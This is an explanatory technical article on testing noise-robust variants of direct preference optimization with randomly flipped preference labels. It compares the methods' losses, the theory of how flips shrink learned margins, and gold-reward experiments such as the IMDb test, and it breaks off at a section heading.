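# Testing noise-robust preference optimization with randomly flipped labels

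## How does a label-flip test work, and which methods are compared in it?

Preference optimization is a late stage in training a language model. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, a person or another model marks the better answer in each pair, and training then makes the marked answers more probable relative to the others. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a widely used method for this stage. Some marks are wrong because human annotators make mistakes, disagree, or guess between equally good answers, and because language models used as annotators have their own biases. Researchers have therefore proposed many variants of DPO meant to tolerate wrong marks.

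Experimenters usually test a noise-robust variant of DPO by deliberately corrupting a dataset. They take public preference data, swap the two answers in a random share of the pairs, train plain DPO and the variant on the result, and compare the two models. This label-flip test is useful because the experimenters know how many labels changed and which ones. It doesn't show whether a winning variant would also help with ordinary annotation errors or outperform a carefully tuned DPO.

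### From preference pairs to the DPO loss

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one labeled chosen and the other rejected. Most work in this area turns such pairs into a training signal with the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. The model gives every answer a hidden score, its reward r, and makes the probability of preferring answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between the rewards:

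P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50 percent, a difference of 1 gives 73 percent and a difference of 3 gives 95 percent. Under this model, annotators can disagree even when every preference is recorded correctly. At a difference of 1, about one in four prefers the answer with the lower reward.

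Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the older way to improve a model using preference pairs. Developers first fit a reward model to the pairs, then train the language model, called the policy, to produce answers with high reward. A penalty keeps the policy close to the reference policy, a frozen starting model that has usually had supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference.

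DPO skips the reward model. The derivation, as Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, set it out, starts from the policy that solves the RLHF problem exactly. That policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Solving this equation for r expresses the reward as β times the log-ratio of policy to reference probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share the prompt, so the extra term cancels in the difference, and what remains is the margin:

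m = β × [ log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)) ]

Here π is the policy and π_ref is the reference policy. DPO substitutes m for the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry model and maximizes the likelihood of the labels, which means minimizing the average of −log σ(m) over all pairs.

A small example shows how a wrong label changes this loss. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the better answer by 12 relative to the reference policy and lowered that of the worse answer by 8. With the correct label, the margin is m = 0.1 × (12 + 8) = 2 and the loss is 0.13. If the labels are swapped and nothing else changes, the margin becomes −2 and the loss rises to 2.13.

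The strength of each training update depends on the slope of the loss, which for DPO has size σ(−m). That is 0.12 for the correct label and 0.88 for the flipped one, so flipping a pair's label makes it move the parameters about seven times as strongly, and in the opposite direction. Before the first step, the policy equals the reference policy, so every margin m is 0 and every pair has a loss of 0.69 and a slope of size 0.5, whatever its label. The imbalance grows as the policy learns to tell good answers from bad. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) and *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) both identify this weighting as DPO's weak point when labels are wrong.

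### The test, step by step

A typical test has four steps.

1. The experimenter picks a preference dataset and a base model, and fine-tunes the model to obtain the reference policy.
2. The experimenter fixes a flip rate ε and, for every training pair, swaps chosen and rejected with probability ε.
3. Every method trains on the same corrupted copy of the data, as Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, specify for their test. Many tests add clean-label DPO, which is plain DPO on the same dataset without the injected flips.
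4. The experimenter scores the trained models by gold reward, preference accuracy or win rate.

Published flip rates run from 0.05 to 0.4. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues used 0.4 on movie reviews, Liang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues used 0.2 and 0.4, and *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) used 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. A rate of 0.4 is severe, because it turns 100 correct labels into 60 correct and 40 wrong ones, and at 0.5 the labels would carry no information.

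Random flips occur independently of what the answers say. This assumption comes from research on classification with noisy labels, which also considers noise that affects one class more often than another. Liang and colleagues point out that this second kind of noise does not apply to preference pairs, because the order in which a dataset lists two answers is arbitrary and swapping them turns one class into the other. The remaining alternative is content-dependent noise, where the probability of a wrong label depends on the pair. For example, an annotator might err more often when two answers are close in quality, or might favor the longer one.

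The injected flips add to any label errors already in the dataset, which are called natural noise. Wang and colleagues warn that a flip rate of zero in their tests does not mean the data is clean, and Wu and colleagues say the same of theirs. "Clean" in clean-label DPO therefore means that the labels are used as published, with no injected flips.

Bad training data can also enter at the fine-tuning stage. Wu and colleagues call this pointwise noise and simulate it by mixing low-quality answers into the data for the reference policy. They call swapped labels pairwise noise, and a label-flip test covers only this kind.

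Gold reward is the average score that a gold reward model, a scoring model treated as the truth, gives to the trained policy's answers. It can be used only on tasks for which such a model exists. Preference accuracy is the share of held-out pairs on which the policy's margin agrees with the label. It takes little compute because the policy doesn't have to generate text, but the held-out labels usually contain natural noise, so even a policy with flawless preferences would score below 100 percent.

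Win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge, usually another language model, prefers the policy's answer to an opponent's. Liang and colleagues count a tie as half a win. The opponent differs from paper to paper. Wu and colleagues use the chosen answers in the dataset, Wang and colleagues use the SFT model, and Cho and colleagues use a model trained by plain DPO. A win rate of 60 percent in one paper therefore can't be compared with 70 percent in another without knowing which opponents were used.

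### The datasets

Four datasets recur, and the source of their labels differs.

**IMDb** is a collection of movie reviews with no preference pairs, so Ray Chowdhury and colleagues created them. They used the first 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each review as a prompt and had GPT-2-large, a small older model fine-tuned on the reviews, write four continuations, which gave six pairs per prompt. A sentiment classifier scored each continuation for positivity, and the higher-scoring one in each pair was labeled as preferred. They kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, which left 10,000 for training and 2,000 for evaluation. The same classifier was also the gold reward model for the trained policies. Because it defines both the labels and the truth, the data has no natural noise, which makes this the cleanest label-flip test but also the least like ordinary annotation.

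**HH**, Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, contains roughly 170,000 dialogues between people and an automated assistant. Its labels come from human feedback on pairs of replies. Some tests use only part of it. Wang and colleagues train on a subset about helpfulness, and Wu and colleagues compute their win rates on single-turn dialogues from the test set.

UltraFeedback has 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from various language models, and GPT-4 scored the answers. Most tests use UltraFeedback Binarized, for which the developers of the Zephyr chat model picked two of the four answers to each prompt and labeled them using GPT-4's scores rather than human preferences.

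In **Reddit TL;DR** (short for "too long; didn't read"), the prompt is a forum post and the answer is a summary of it. The posts come from a 2017 corpus. For the labels, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues collected human preferences between summaries in 2020.

### Losses that start from a flip rate

Suppose that random flips occur at rate ε. A policy with margin m then gives the label in the dataset the probability

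(1 − ε) σ(m) + ε σ(−m)

The first term covers the case where the label was not flipped, and the second covers the case where it was. Three of the methods compared differ in how they treat this expression.

Conservative DPO (cDPO), from a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, applies label smoothing, an old device against overconfident classifiers. Its loss is a weighted average of the DPO loss for the given label and the DPO loss for the reverse label:

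cDPO: −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that this loss is an upper bound on the negative logarithm of the probability above. It gives each pair a finite target margin. With ε = 0.2, the loss is smallest at m = log 4, about 1.39, so training reduces any larger margin toward that value. The appendix of *ROPO* prints cDPO with the two weights swapped, and code written that way would train the policy toward the rejected answers.

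Robust DPO (rDPO) is the proposal of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues themselves. It subtracts the reverse loss where cDPO adds it, and rescales:

rDPO: [ −(1 − ε) log σ(m) + ε log σ(−m) ] / (1 − 2ε)

rDPO is designed to give an unbiased estimate, meaning that its loss on noisy labels, averaged over the random flips, equals the DPO loss on the original labels. In the earlier example with ε = 0.2, the pair with m = 2 has an rDPO loss of −0.54 under its correct label and 2.79 under the flipped one. The average with weights 0.8 and 0.2 is 0.13, which equals the DPO loss on the correct label. The drawbacks are that the loss can fall below zero without limit as m grows, and that a flipped pair has a higher loss than under DPO. The correction holds only on average over many pairs.

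Wang and colleagues arrive at their loss, unbiased DPO (UDPO), by another road. They ask what margin a policy would have learned without noise and substitute that margin into the DPO loss:

UDPO: −log [ (e^m + a) / (e^m + 1) ], with a = ε / (1 − ε)

This expression equals, up to a constant, the negative logarithm of the noisy-label probability. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had started from the same expression two years earlier but rejected it because, for a fixed policy, its average over the flips differs from the DPO loss on the original labels. "Unbiased" therefore refers to the value of the loss in rDPO, but to the policy that minimizes the loss in UDPO. The UDPO loss is also bounded above by −log a, and its slope approaches zero as the policy contradicts a label more strongly. A rescaled version, α-UDPO, multiplies the loss by a constant so that its steepest slope is 1.

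### Losses that reweight pairs without a flip rate

Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces the logarithm with a square. In this notation, its loss is (m − 1/2)² up to a constant factor, so every pair has the same target margin of one half. IPO was not designed for flipped labels, but testers include it because it stops margins from growing indefinitely and does not assume the Bradley–Terry model.

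Dr. DPO, from Wu and colleagues, changes how the pairs combine. In place of the plain average of log σ(m) it minimizes

Dr. DPO: −β′ log [ average over pairs of σ(m)^(1/β′) ]

In the gradient, each pair has an extra weight proportional to σ(m)^(1/β′), which is small when the policy contradicts the label. A smaller β′ makes the weights differ more, and a very large β′ gives plain DPO. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs whose values of log σ(m) are −0.1 and −1.0, where the second pair has a flipped label. At β′ = 0.1 the weights are about 2 and 0, so the flipped pair has almost no effect on the gradient. At their default of β′ = 1, the same formula gives about 1.4 and 0.6. The loss is named after distributionally robust optimization, although that method ordinarily raises the weight of the examples a model fits worst, while this loss lowers it.

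*ROPO* combines three devices. The first is a loss that mixes the DPO loss with the bounded term σ(−m):

ROPO: [ 4α / (1 + α)² ] × [ −log σ(m) + α σ(−m) ]

Liang and colleagues set α to 14 in their main runs, so the bounded term dominates. Its slope is largest near m = 0 and shrinks for pairs that the policy strongly contradicts. Partway through training, the second device filters out the 20 percent of pairs with the highest loss. The third device replaces some of the removed pairs. For each discarded prompt, the current policy generates three new answers, each new answer is paired as the rejected answer with each original answer, and the candidate pair with the lowest loss joins the dataset. ROPO and DPO therefore differ in training data as well as in loss, unless the experimenter switches off the second and third devices.

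The next table gives the slope of each loss for the pair from the earlier example, first under the correct label and then under the flipped one. A positive number means the loss moves the policy toward the label, and a negative number means it moves the policy away. The assumed flip rate in cDPO, rDPO and UDPO is 0.2. For Dr. DPO, β′ is 1 and the average of σ(m) in the batch is 0.5.

| Method | Correct label (m = 2) | Flipped label (m = −2) |
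|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| cDPO | −0.08 | 0.68 |
| rDPO | 0.45 | 1.21 |
| UDPO | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| IPO | −3.00 | 5.00 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| ROPO (loss only) | 0.40 | 0.59 |

The contrast within a row matters more than the contrast between rows, because the learning rate can compensate for differences in overall scale. Only Dr. DPO gives correct and flipped labels slopes of equal size here. The flipped pair has a larger slope in rDPO than in DPO, but four correct pairs at 0.45 outweigh one flipped pair at 1.21. The net average over the five is 0.12, the same as DPO's slope on a correct label.

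### Methods that correct individual pairs

The remaining methods try to identify which labels are wrong. They all treat a margin that contradicts the label as evidence of an error, and they can train on a suspect pair with its label reversed instead of only reducing the pair's weight.

RE-PO, by Xiaoyang Cao and colleagues (2026), estimates how reliable each label is and uses the estimates to weight the observed label and its reverse. Cho and colleagues describe it as a procedure in the style of expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating hidden quantities and refitting the model.

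PLC-DPO sorts pairs into three states: clean, flipped and tied. It first standardizes each margin with a running mean and standard deviation, because margins grow during training. A high standardized margin raises the score for "clean", a low one raises the score for "flipped", and one near zero raises the score for "tied". PLC-DPO converts the scores into three weights that sum to one and uses them to combine three losses: −log σ(m) for clean, −log σ(−m) for flipped, and log(1 + e^|m|), which is smallest at m = 0, for tied. Early margins are weak evidence about the labels, so training begins with plain DPO and gradually adds the correction, which is stronger for pairs where one state clearly dominates.

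RW-DPO, from Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, returns to the noisy-label probability and gives every pair its own reliability w in place of a common 1 − ε:

w σ(m) + (1 − w) σ(−m)

A pair with w = 1 trains as in DPO, one with w = 1/2 has no influence, and one with w = 0 trains in reverse. If every pair's weight were free, the model could fit any set of labels, so Luo and colleagues penalize departures from w = 1. The procedure starts from a finished DPO fit and alternates between updating the weights and updating the policy. In the first round, only pairs whose margin is more than a set number of standard deviations below zero lose weight. The penalty on those pairs is smaller in the next round, so their weights can fall further, as far as w = 0. The starting point matters because negating every label and replacing every w with 1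 − w leaves the objective unchanged. Starting from DPO selects the solution in which most labels are treated as correct.

### Who receives the true flip rate?

In theory, rDPO needs the flip rate, ε, and cDPO takes it as a setting. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume a known flip rate in their proofs but tune it in practice. Other researchers who use the two methods as baselines can give them an advantage. Liang and colleagues chose the other settings on data without injected flips and kept them at higher flip rates, but they searched for the best ε in rDPO and cDPO again for every dataset and flip rate. Their candidates included both true values, 0.2 and 0.4, which comes close to giving the methods the correct flip rate. Cho and colleagues may have tested a different loss under the name rDPO, because their list of baselines credits it to a 2024 paper by Park and colleagues.

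UDPO's constant a encodes an assumed flip rate, which Wang and colleagues tune. They prove that assuming too high a rate does not change the optimum, provided that one answer in every pair is always the better one. An experimenter using UDPO could therefore overestimate the rate on purpose, which is not an option with cDPO or rDPO.

DPO, IPO, Dr. DPO, ROPO, PLC-DPO and RW-DPO are not given the flip rate ε, and RE-PO uses estimates in its place. But several of these methods have a setting that works like a guess about the noise, such as the 20 percent that ROPO discards, the β′ of Dr. DPO or the cut-off in RW-DPO. Tuning such a setting separately for each flip rate would give the method some information about ε. Cho and colleagues avoided this in their flip test by running PLC-DPO with one fixed recipe at every rate.

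## What does a random flip do to the data in theory?

Take one prompt with two answers, A and B, and let p be the probability that the dataset's label favors A. Under the Bradley–Terry model p = σ(d), where d is the reward of A minus the reward of B, or the true margin. An experimenter who then swaps labels at rate ε changes the probability of finding A marked as chosen to

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

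This is the noisy-label probability from which cDPO, rDPO and UDPO start, with p in place of σ(m). Subtracting one half from both sides gives

q − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2)

As long as ε is below one half, the factor 1 − 2ε is positive, so q lies on the same side of one half as p. If most labels favored A before the flips, most still favor A afterward. For example, at ε = 0.2, a probability of 0.6 becomes 0.56. With enough labels, it is therefore still possible to tell which answer is better.

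Errors already in the dataset are part of p. If they were random too, the factors would multiply. A natural error rate of 10 percent followed by a flip rate of 20 percent would leave 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 of the original distance from one half, the same as a single flip rate of 26 percent.

### How much the log-odds shrink

DPO learns more than the order of two answers. It also fits the strength of each preference, and random flips distort that. For a single pair with very many labels, the average DPO loss is −q log σ(m) − (1 − q) log σ(−m), which is smallest where σ(m) = q. The margin therefore settles at the log-odds of q, meaning log(q / (1 − q)). Without flips it would settle at the log-odds of p, which is d. Writing a for ε / (1 − ε), the margin after flips is

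log(q / (1 − q)) = log[ (e^d + a) / (1 + a e^d) ]

Wang and colleagues use the same relation in reverse to derive UDPO.

Near d = 0 this function has slope 1 − 2ε, so close pairs keep about that share of their log-odds. The slope falls as d moves away from zero, and clear preferences therefore lose a larger share. However large d becomes, the margin after flips can't exceed log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 1.39 at ε = 0.2 and only 0.41 at ε = 0.4. For ε = 0.2 the numbers are:

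| p before flips | q after flips | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 59% |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 2.20 | 1.05 | 48% |
| 0.99 | 0.794 | 4.60 | 1.35 | 29% |

Flips also shrink the difference between clear and very clear preferences. The log-odds at p = 0.99 are more than twice those at p = 0.9 before flipping, but only 29 percent higher afterward.

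Wang and colleagues demonstrate the ceiling in a toy experiment. They drew labels for a single pair in which one answer is always better, flipped 20 or 40 percent of them, and trained for 5,000 steps on batches of 4,096 labels. With the ordinary loss, the preference probability converged to 1 − ε, which corresponds to the ceiling. It did not level off there when they used the unbiased loss with a matching value of a.

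The shrinkage had already appeared in work on privacy. In *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023) studied annotators who protect their privacy by flipping their own answers with a known probability ε. They proved that the log-odds after flipping are at most 1 − ε times the original. This bound is loose. At ε = 0.2 it allows up to 80 percent of the original log-odds to remain, while close pairs keep about 60 percent and clear ones keep less.

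### Why a smaller β should undo much of the damage

The text a policy writes depends on its probabilities, not on the margin m. Let the shift h = m/β be how far training has moved the log-probability gap between A and B from its value in the reference policy. With clean labels, unlimited data and a policy flexible enough to fit every pair, DPO reaches h = d/β. With random flips, it reaches about (1 − 2ε)d/β on close pairs, so the policy stays nearer to the reference, as it would with a larger β.

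That suggests a simple remedy. Replacing β by (1 − 2ε)β nearly restores the clean shift on close pairs, with no new loss and no attempt to find the flipped labels. For an original β of 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the reduced value is 0.06, and the shifts are:

| p | Clean labels, β = 0.1 | Flipped labels, β = 0.1 | Flipped labels, β = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| 0.9 | 22.0 | 10.5 | 17.4 |
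| 0.99 | 46.0 | 13.5 | 22.5 |

The smaller β recovers 99 percent of the clean shift at p = 0.6, 79 percent at p = 0.9 and 49 percent at p = 0.99. Lowering β further would help the clear pairs but overshoot on the close ones. It is hard to say how much the remaining gap matters. If a policy had only two answers and began at even odds, a shift of 10.5 would already give the better one more than 99.99 percent of the probability, but a language model spreads its probability over a vast number of answers.

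If plain DPO does badly in flip tests mainly because its margins shrink, lowering β should close most of the performance gap with the robust methods. Experiments that vary β can test this prediction.

Two of the assumptions behind it are doubtful for real datasets. One is that p lies strictly between 0 and 1. In the IMDb test, the review with the higher classifier score is always labelled as preferred, so p is 1 for that review and the clean log-odds are infinite. If a policy could fit each pair separately, there would be no finite clean solution for a smaller β to restore. After flips, its target would be log((1 − ε)/ε) for every pair, however large the gap in quality. A policy that has to treat similar pairs alike behaves more as if p were between 0 and 1.

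The other assumption is unlimited data. Most datasets contain one label per pair, and a large model can memorize those labels, including the wrong ones. The value q describes what a policy learns from many similar pairs before it starts memorizing individual labels, so the result also depends on when training stops.

Simulations by Luo and colleagues support the prediction in a simpler setting. Their model computes each margin as a weighted sum of features. The direction of the weight vector determines how the model ranks answers, and its length sets the size of the margins. They argue that when the features are symmetrically distributed, random flips shrink the estimated vector without changing its direction. In their runs, with Gaussian features and flip rates from 0.1 to 0.4, DPO and rDPO both missed the true direction by an average of 0.383 radians (about 22 degrees), and the other methods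 missed it by 0.374 to 0.391. The relative error, which also counts errors in length, was 0.632 for DPO, 0.406 for rDPO and 0.381 for RW-DPO.

Nearly all of the robust methods' advantage there was in the length of the weight vector, which β controls in DPO. The size of DPO's error is also consistent with this shrinkage. If the weights shrank by a factor of exactly 1 − 2ε with no other error, the relative error would be 2ε, or 0.4 at ε = 0.2. Luo and colleagues measured 0.563, and some excess is expected because clear pairs shrink more and the sample is finite.

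### The cost in data

A fit to the correct labels in the same simulations missed the direction by only 0.150 radians, so flips harmed the ranking of answers, and none of the losses repaired much of that harm. Flips cause this harm by removing information from the labels. For a pair near even odds, they multiply the distance of q from one half by 1 − 2ε, while the random scatter of the labels stays about the same. The scatter of an average over n labels falls as 1/√n, so matching the precision of clean labels takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many flipped labels.

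In theory, n labels with a flip rate of ε carry about as much information as (1 − 2ε)²n clean ones. The factor (1 − 2ε)² is 0.36 at ε = 0.2 and 0.04 at ε = 0.4, so at a flip rate of 0.4 the 10,000 training pairs of the IMDb test carry about as much information as 400 clean pairs. Clear pairs lose even more, because flips add randomness to labels that had little before. At p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, the factor is 0.17 instead of 0.36.

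Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove a matching result for rDPO. With k trained parameters and n preference pairs, the error in the estimated parameters is at most of the order

(1 / (1 − 2ε)) × √(k/n)

Under the coverage condition below, the same order holds for the shortfall in reward. The proof needs several assumptions:

- The policy is log-linear, meaning that the logarithm of an answer's probability is, up to normalization, a weighted sum of fixed features. In a language model this would correspond to training only the last layer.
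- The learner knows the flip rate ε.
- The answers sampled from the SFT policy have good coverage, so that they vary in every direction of the feature space. A direction in which they never vary can't be learned from comparisons.

For a neural policy, the parameter bound has an additional term that does not vanish as n grows. The constant in front also rises roughly exponentially with the largest margin the policy can express, and a largest margin of 5 contributes a factor of about 150. The theorem is therefore better evidence for how the error scales with ε than for how large the error will be in any given run.

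Where the sampled pairs cover the features poorly, the original bound on lost reward has a term that falls only as n^(−1/4). Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, improve this to n^(−1/2) for the same method. They also note that the factor 1/(1 − 2ε) matches a lower bound from the privacy analysis of Chowdhury and colleagues, so no estimator can improve on it by more than a constant factor. The result depends on the flips being random. If an adversary inspects the data and then chooses which labels to change, Zhou and colleagues' bound includes an error term that more data does not remove.

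None of this shows that rDPO beats a well-tuned DPO. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' theorem compares rDPO on flipped labels with DPO on clean labels, and the shrinkage argument suggests that much of plain DPO's error on flipped labels is an error of scale.

### cDPO and rDPO as functions of the margin

The two best-known corrections differ from DPO by a single term. Because σ(m)/σ(−m) = e^m, the loss for the reversed label is −log σ(−m) = −log σ(m) + m. Substituting this into the two definitions, with L = −log σ(m) for the DPO loss, gives

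cDPO: L + εm

rDPO: L − εm / (1 − 2ε)

So cDPO penalizes a large margin, while rDPO rewards one. By the same algebra, if a pair has margin m under its original label, flipping that label with probability ε raises the expected loss of plain DPO from L to L + εm. DPO on flipped labels therefore has the same expected loss as cDPO on the original labels.

This makes cDPO an odd remedy for random flips, because it smooths the flipped labels a second time. At ε = 0.2, the combined effect equals plain DPO with a flip rate of 0.32. Close pairs keep (1 − 2ε)² of their log-odds, or 36 percent, and the ceiling drops from 1.39 to 0.75. Consistent with this, cDPO had a larger relative error than plain DPO at every flip rate in the simulations of Luo and colleagues, for example 0.612 against 0.563 at ε = 0.2. The advantage of cDPO is its finite target margin, log((1 − ε)/ε), which caps the margin even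 of a memorized pair.

The identity for rDPO also shows why that loss is unbiased. A flip reverses the sign of m, so the extra term averages −εm over the flips, and adding this to L + εm gives L.

The same term removes the lower bound on the loss, so training never stops pushing the margin up. DPO's slope shrinks toward zero once the policy agrees with a label, and is below 0.01 at m = 5. The size of rDPO's slope never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.33 at ε = 0.2 and 2 at ε = 0.4, while DPO's slope cannot exceed 1 on any pair. A policy that has memorized a flipped label therefore keeps being pushed to raise the margin in the wrong direction. The proof avoids this problem by assuming bounded parameters, but in an actual training run only the learning rate and the number of steps limit them.

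The cancellation is also noisy. The standard deviation of a pair's rDPO loss over the random flips is |m| √(ε(1 − ε)) / (1 − 2ε). For a margin of m = 2, it is 1.3 at ε = 0.2 and 4.9 at ε = 0.4, although the DPO loss that rDPO estimates is only 0.13.

cDPO and rDPO move the margin in opposite directions, but *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) prints the cDPO formula under the name rDPO. A result for "rDPO" is therefore hard to interpret without checking which sign the experimenters used.

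### How well can anyone spot a single flip?

Correcting individual pairs would avoid these averages, but one label per pair reveals little. Luo and colleagues consider a judge who knows the true margin d exactly, sees one label, and has to decide whether someone flipped it. If flipped and unflipped are equally likely beforehand, the lowest possible error rate is

1 / (1 + e^|d|)

If an honest annotator prefers the higher-reward answer with probability p, they prefer the lower-reward one with probability 1 − p. That is 40 percent when p = 0.6, 10 percent when p = 0.9 and 1 percent when p = 0.99. On a close pair, a flipped label looks just like an ordinary disagreement.

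Equal prior odds of a flip and no flip would mean that half of all labels were flipped. At a flip rate of 0.2, the chance that a label contradicting the true preference is a flip is 27 percent at p = 0.6, 69 percent at p = 0.9 and 96 percent at p = 0.99. This chance exceeds one half only when the true margin exceeds log((1 − ε)/ε), which is also the ceiling on the log-odds. At this flip rate, reversing labels that contradict the true preference on pairs with p below 0.8 would therefore introduce more errors than it removed, even with perfect knowledge of the margins.

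Finding every flip in a dataset is harder still. Luo and colleagues prove that it can be done if the true margins are somewhat above log n, where n is the number of pairs. For 10,000 pairs, log n is 9.2, and a margin that large means annotators would agree about 9,999 times in 10,000. They also show that if a fixed share of the pairs has margins below some constant, the chance of recovering all the flips goes to zero as the dataset grows.

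Some flipped labels can be detected where preferences are clear. In one set of simulations, Luo and colleagues flipped only pairs whose true margin met a minimum threshold. RW-DPO flagged 70 percent of the flips at a threshold of 1.5 and 98 percent at 4.5, and the share of its flags that were correct rose from 83 to 94 percent. Random flips are harder for such methods to detect because they are as likely to affect close pairs as clear ones.

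## What do experiments with a gold reward model show?

Luo and colleagues could compare their estimates with the true preferences because they had set those preferences themselves. A gold reward model gives similar control in a test on a language model. Its scores define which answer is better, so the only noise in the labels comes from the random flips, and the noise rate equals the flip rate ε.

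The same model can also grade what the trained policy writes, so no second judge with different tastes comes between training and evaluation.

### From robots to language models

Robotics researchers used this design before language-model researchers did. They often trained simulated robots on preferences from a simulated teacher that always picked the behavior with the higher reward. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) added teachers with various flaws, including one called Mistake that gave the wrong answer with probability 0.1. Lee and colleagues measured each robot's true reward as a share of what ordinary reinforcement learning achieved with the true reward. On two walking tasks and two manipulation tasks, the two algorithms they tested often did poorly when the teacher could give wrong labels.

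In those tasks the reward is a formula that comes with the simulator. No formula measures the quality of a summary or a chat answer, so language-model researchers use a large trained model instead. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton did this in 2023 to study overoptimization, in which a policy keeps raising its score on a learned reward model while its true quality falls. Their gold model had 6.9 billion parameters and gave noise-free labels to the pairs used to train smaller reward models.

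In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) simulated annotators by prompting commercial language models in 13 different ways, then randomly flipped 25 percent of the resulting labels for training. They did not flip the evaluation labels, because uniform noise does not change how models rank. The variability from the 13 annotators and the random flips made the simulation more realistic. They saw overoptimization with these training labels, as they did with human labels, but not with labels from a single GPT-4 prompt.

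In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and also mislabeled 25 percent of the pairs. They trained five reward models on the noisy labels and combined their scores. Using the combined scores instead of a single model's to pick the best of many sampled answers improved the final gold reward by about 30 percent without label noise and about 75 percent with it.

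Coste and colleagues chose a flip rate of 25 percent because human annotators often disagree at about that rate. But two annotators who each err at random on 25 percent of pairs would disagree on 37.5 percent of them. If random errors were the only cause, a disagreement rate of 25 percent would imply a flip rate of about 15 percent.

### The IMDb test of rDPO

In 2024, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues applied the gold-reward design to robust DPO losses, using the sentiment classifier as the gold model. They flipped labels in the 10,000 IMDb training pairs at a rate of ε = 0.4, then trained GPT-2-large with each DPO-type method for 1,000 steps of 16 pairs, or 1.6 passes through the data.

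The comparison included SLiC, a loss that stops pushing a pair once its margin reaches 1. It also included RLHF with a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). In the variants cPPO and rPPO, the corrections from cDPO and rDPO apply to the training of the reward model. The final scores were:

| Method | Mean reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.02 |
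| rDPO | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| SLiC | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| DPO | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| cDPO | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| IPO | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| PPO, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| rPPO | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| cPPO | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| PPO | 0.78 | 0.41 |

rDPO matched clean-label DPO even though 40 percent of its labels were wrong. Plain DPO lost 0.11, and its score had been higher earlier in the run. cDPO ended below plain DPO, which fits the argument that it smooths flipped labels a second time. However, the same correction raised PPO's score from 0.78 to 0.87.

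The standard deviations measure the spread across generated reviews, so they don't show how much a second training run would differ. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so with a mean of 0.88 the standard deviation can be at most 0.325. The observed value is 0.32, which means that nearly every review scored close to 0 or 1 and that the mean reward is roughly the share of positive reviews. Plain DPO therefore wrote a negative review about one time in eight, and cDPO about one time in six.

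The tie between rDPO and clean-label DPO is less impressive than it looks, because both score at the top of a scale that ends at 1. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' theorem allows an error five times as large at ε = 0.4 as with clean labels, but there is almost no room on this scale for the extra error to show.

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to avoid the ceiling. It uses the same classifier but converts the probability of positive sentiment into log-odds, so that 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. It then computes preference probabilities from these rewards with the Bradley–Terry model. A review that scores 0.6 is preferred to one that scores 0.4 with a probability of 69 percent, whereas in the rDPO test it would always win before any labels were flipped. The experiments included Qwen2.5-7B, a much larger model than GPT-2-large.

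Removing the pairs whose scores differed by 0.1 or less also made the rDPO test easier, because a single label is least informative when the scores are close. The filter compares probabilities, so it also discards some pairs that are far apart in log-odds. For example, reviews that score 0.999 and 0.95 differ by almost 4 in log-odds but by only 0.049 in probability.

What remains is close to a single rule, that positive reviews are better than negative ones. At ε = 0.4, about 6,000 of 10,000 labels would agree with that rule and 4,000 would contradict it. The difference of 2,000 is about 20 times its standard deviation, so the direction of the preference is clear. Plain DPO's lower score is more likely to come from margins that are too small, or from memorized wrong labels, than from uncertainty about which reviews are better.

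Mean reward also doesn't account for how far a policy has moved from the reference policy. rDPO never stops increasing margins, which suits a task where a more positive review is always better and the measure doesn't penalize distance. Coste and colleagues avoided this problem by plotting gold reward against KL divergence, a standard measure of how far a policy has moved.

### The same test with ten seeds

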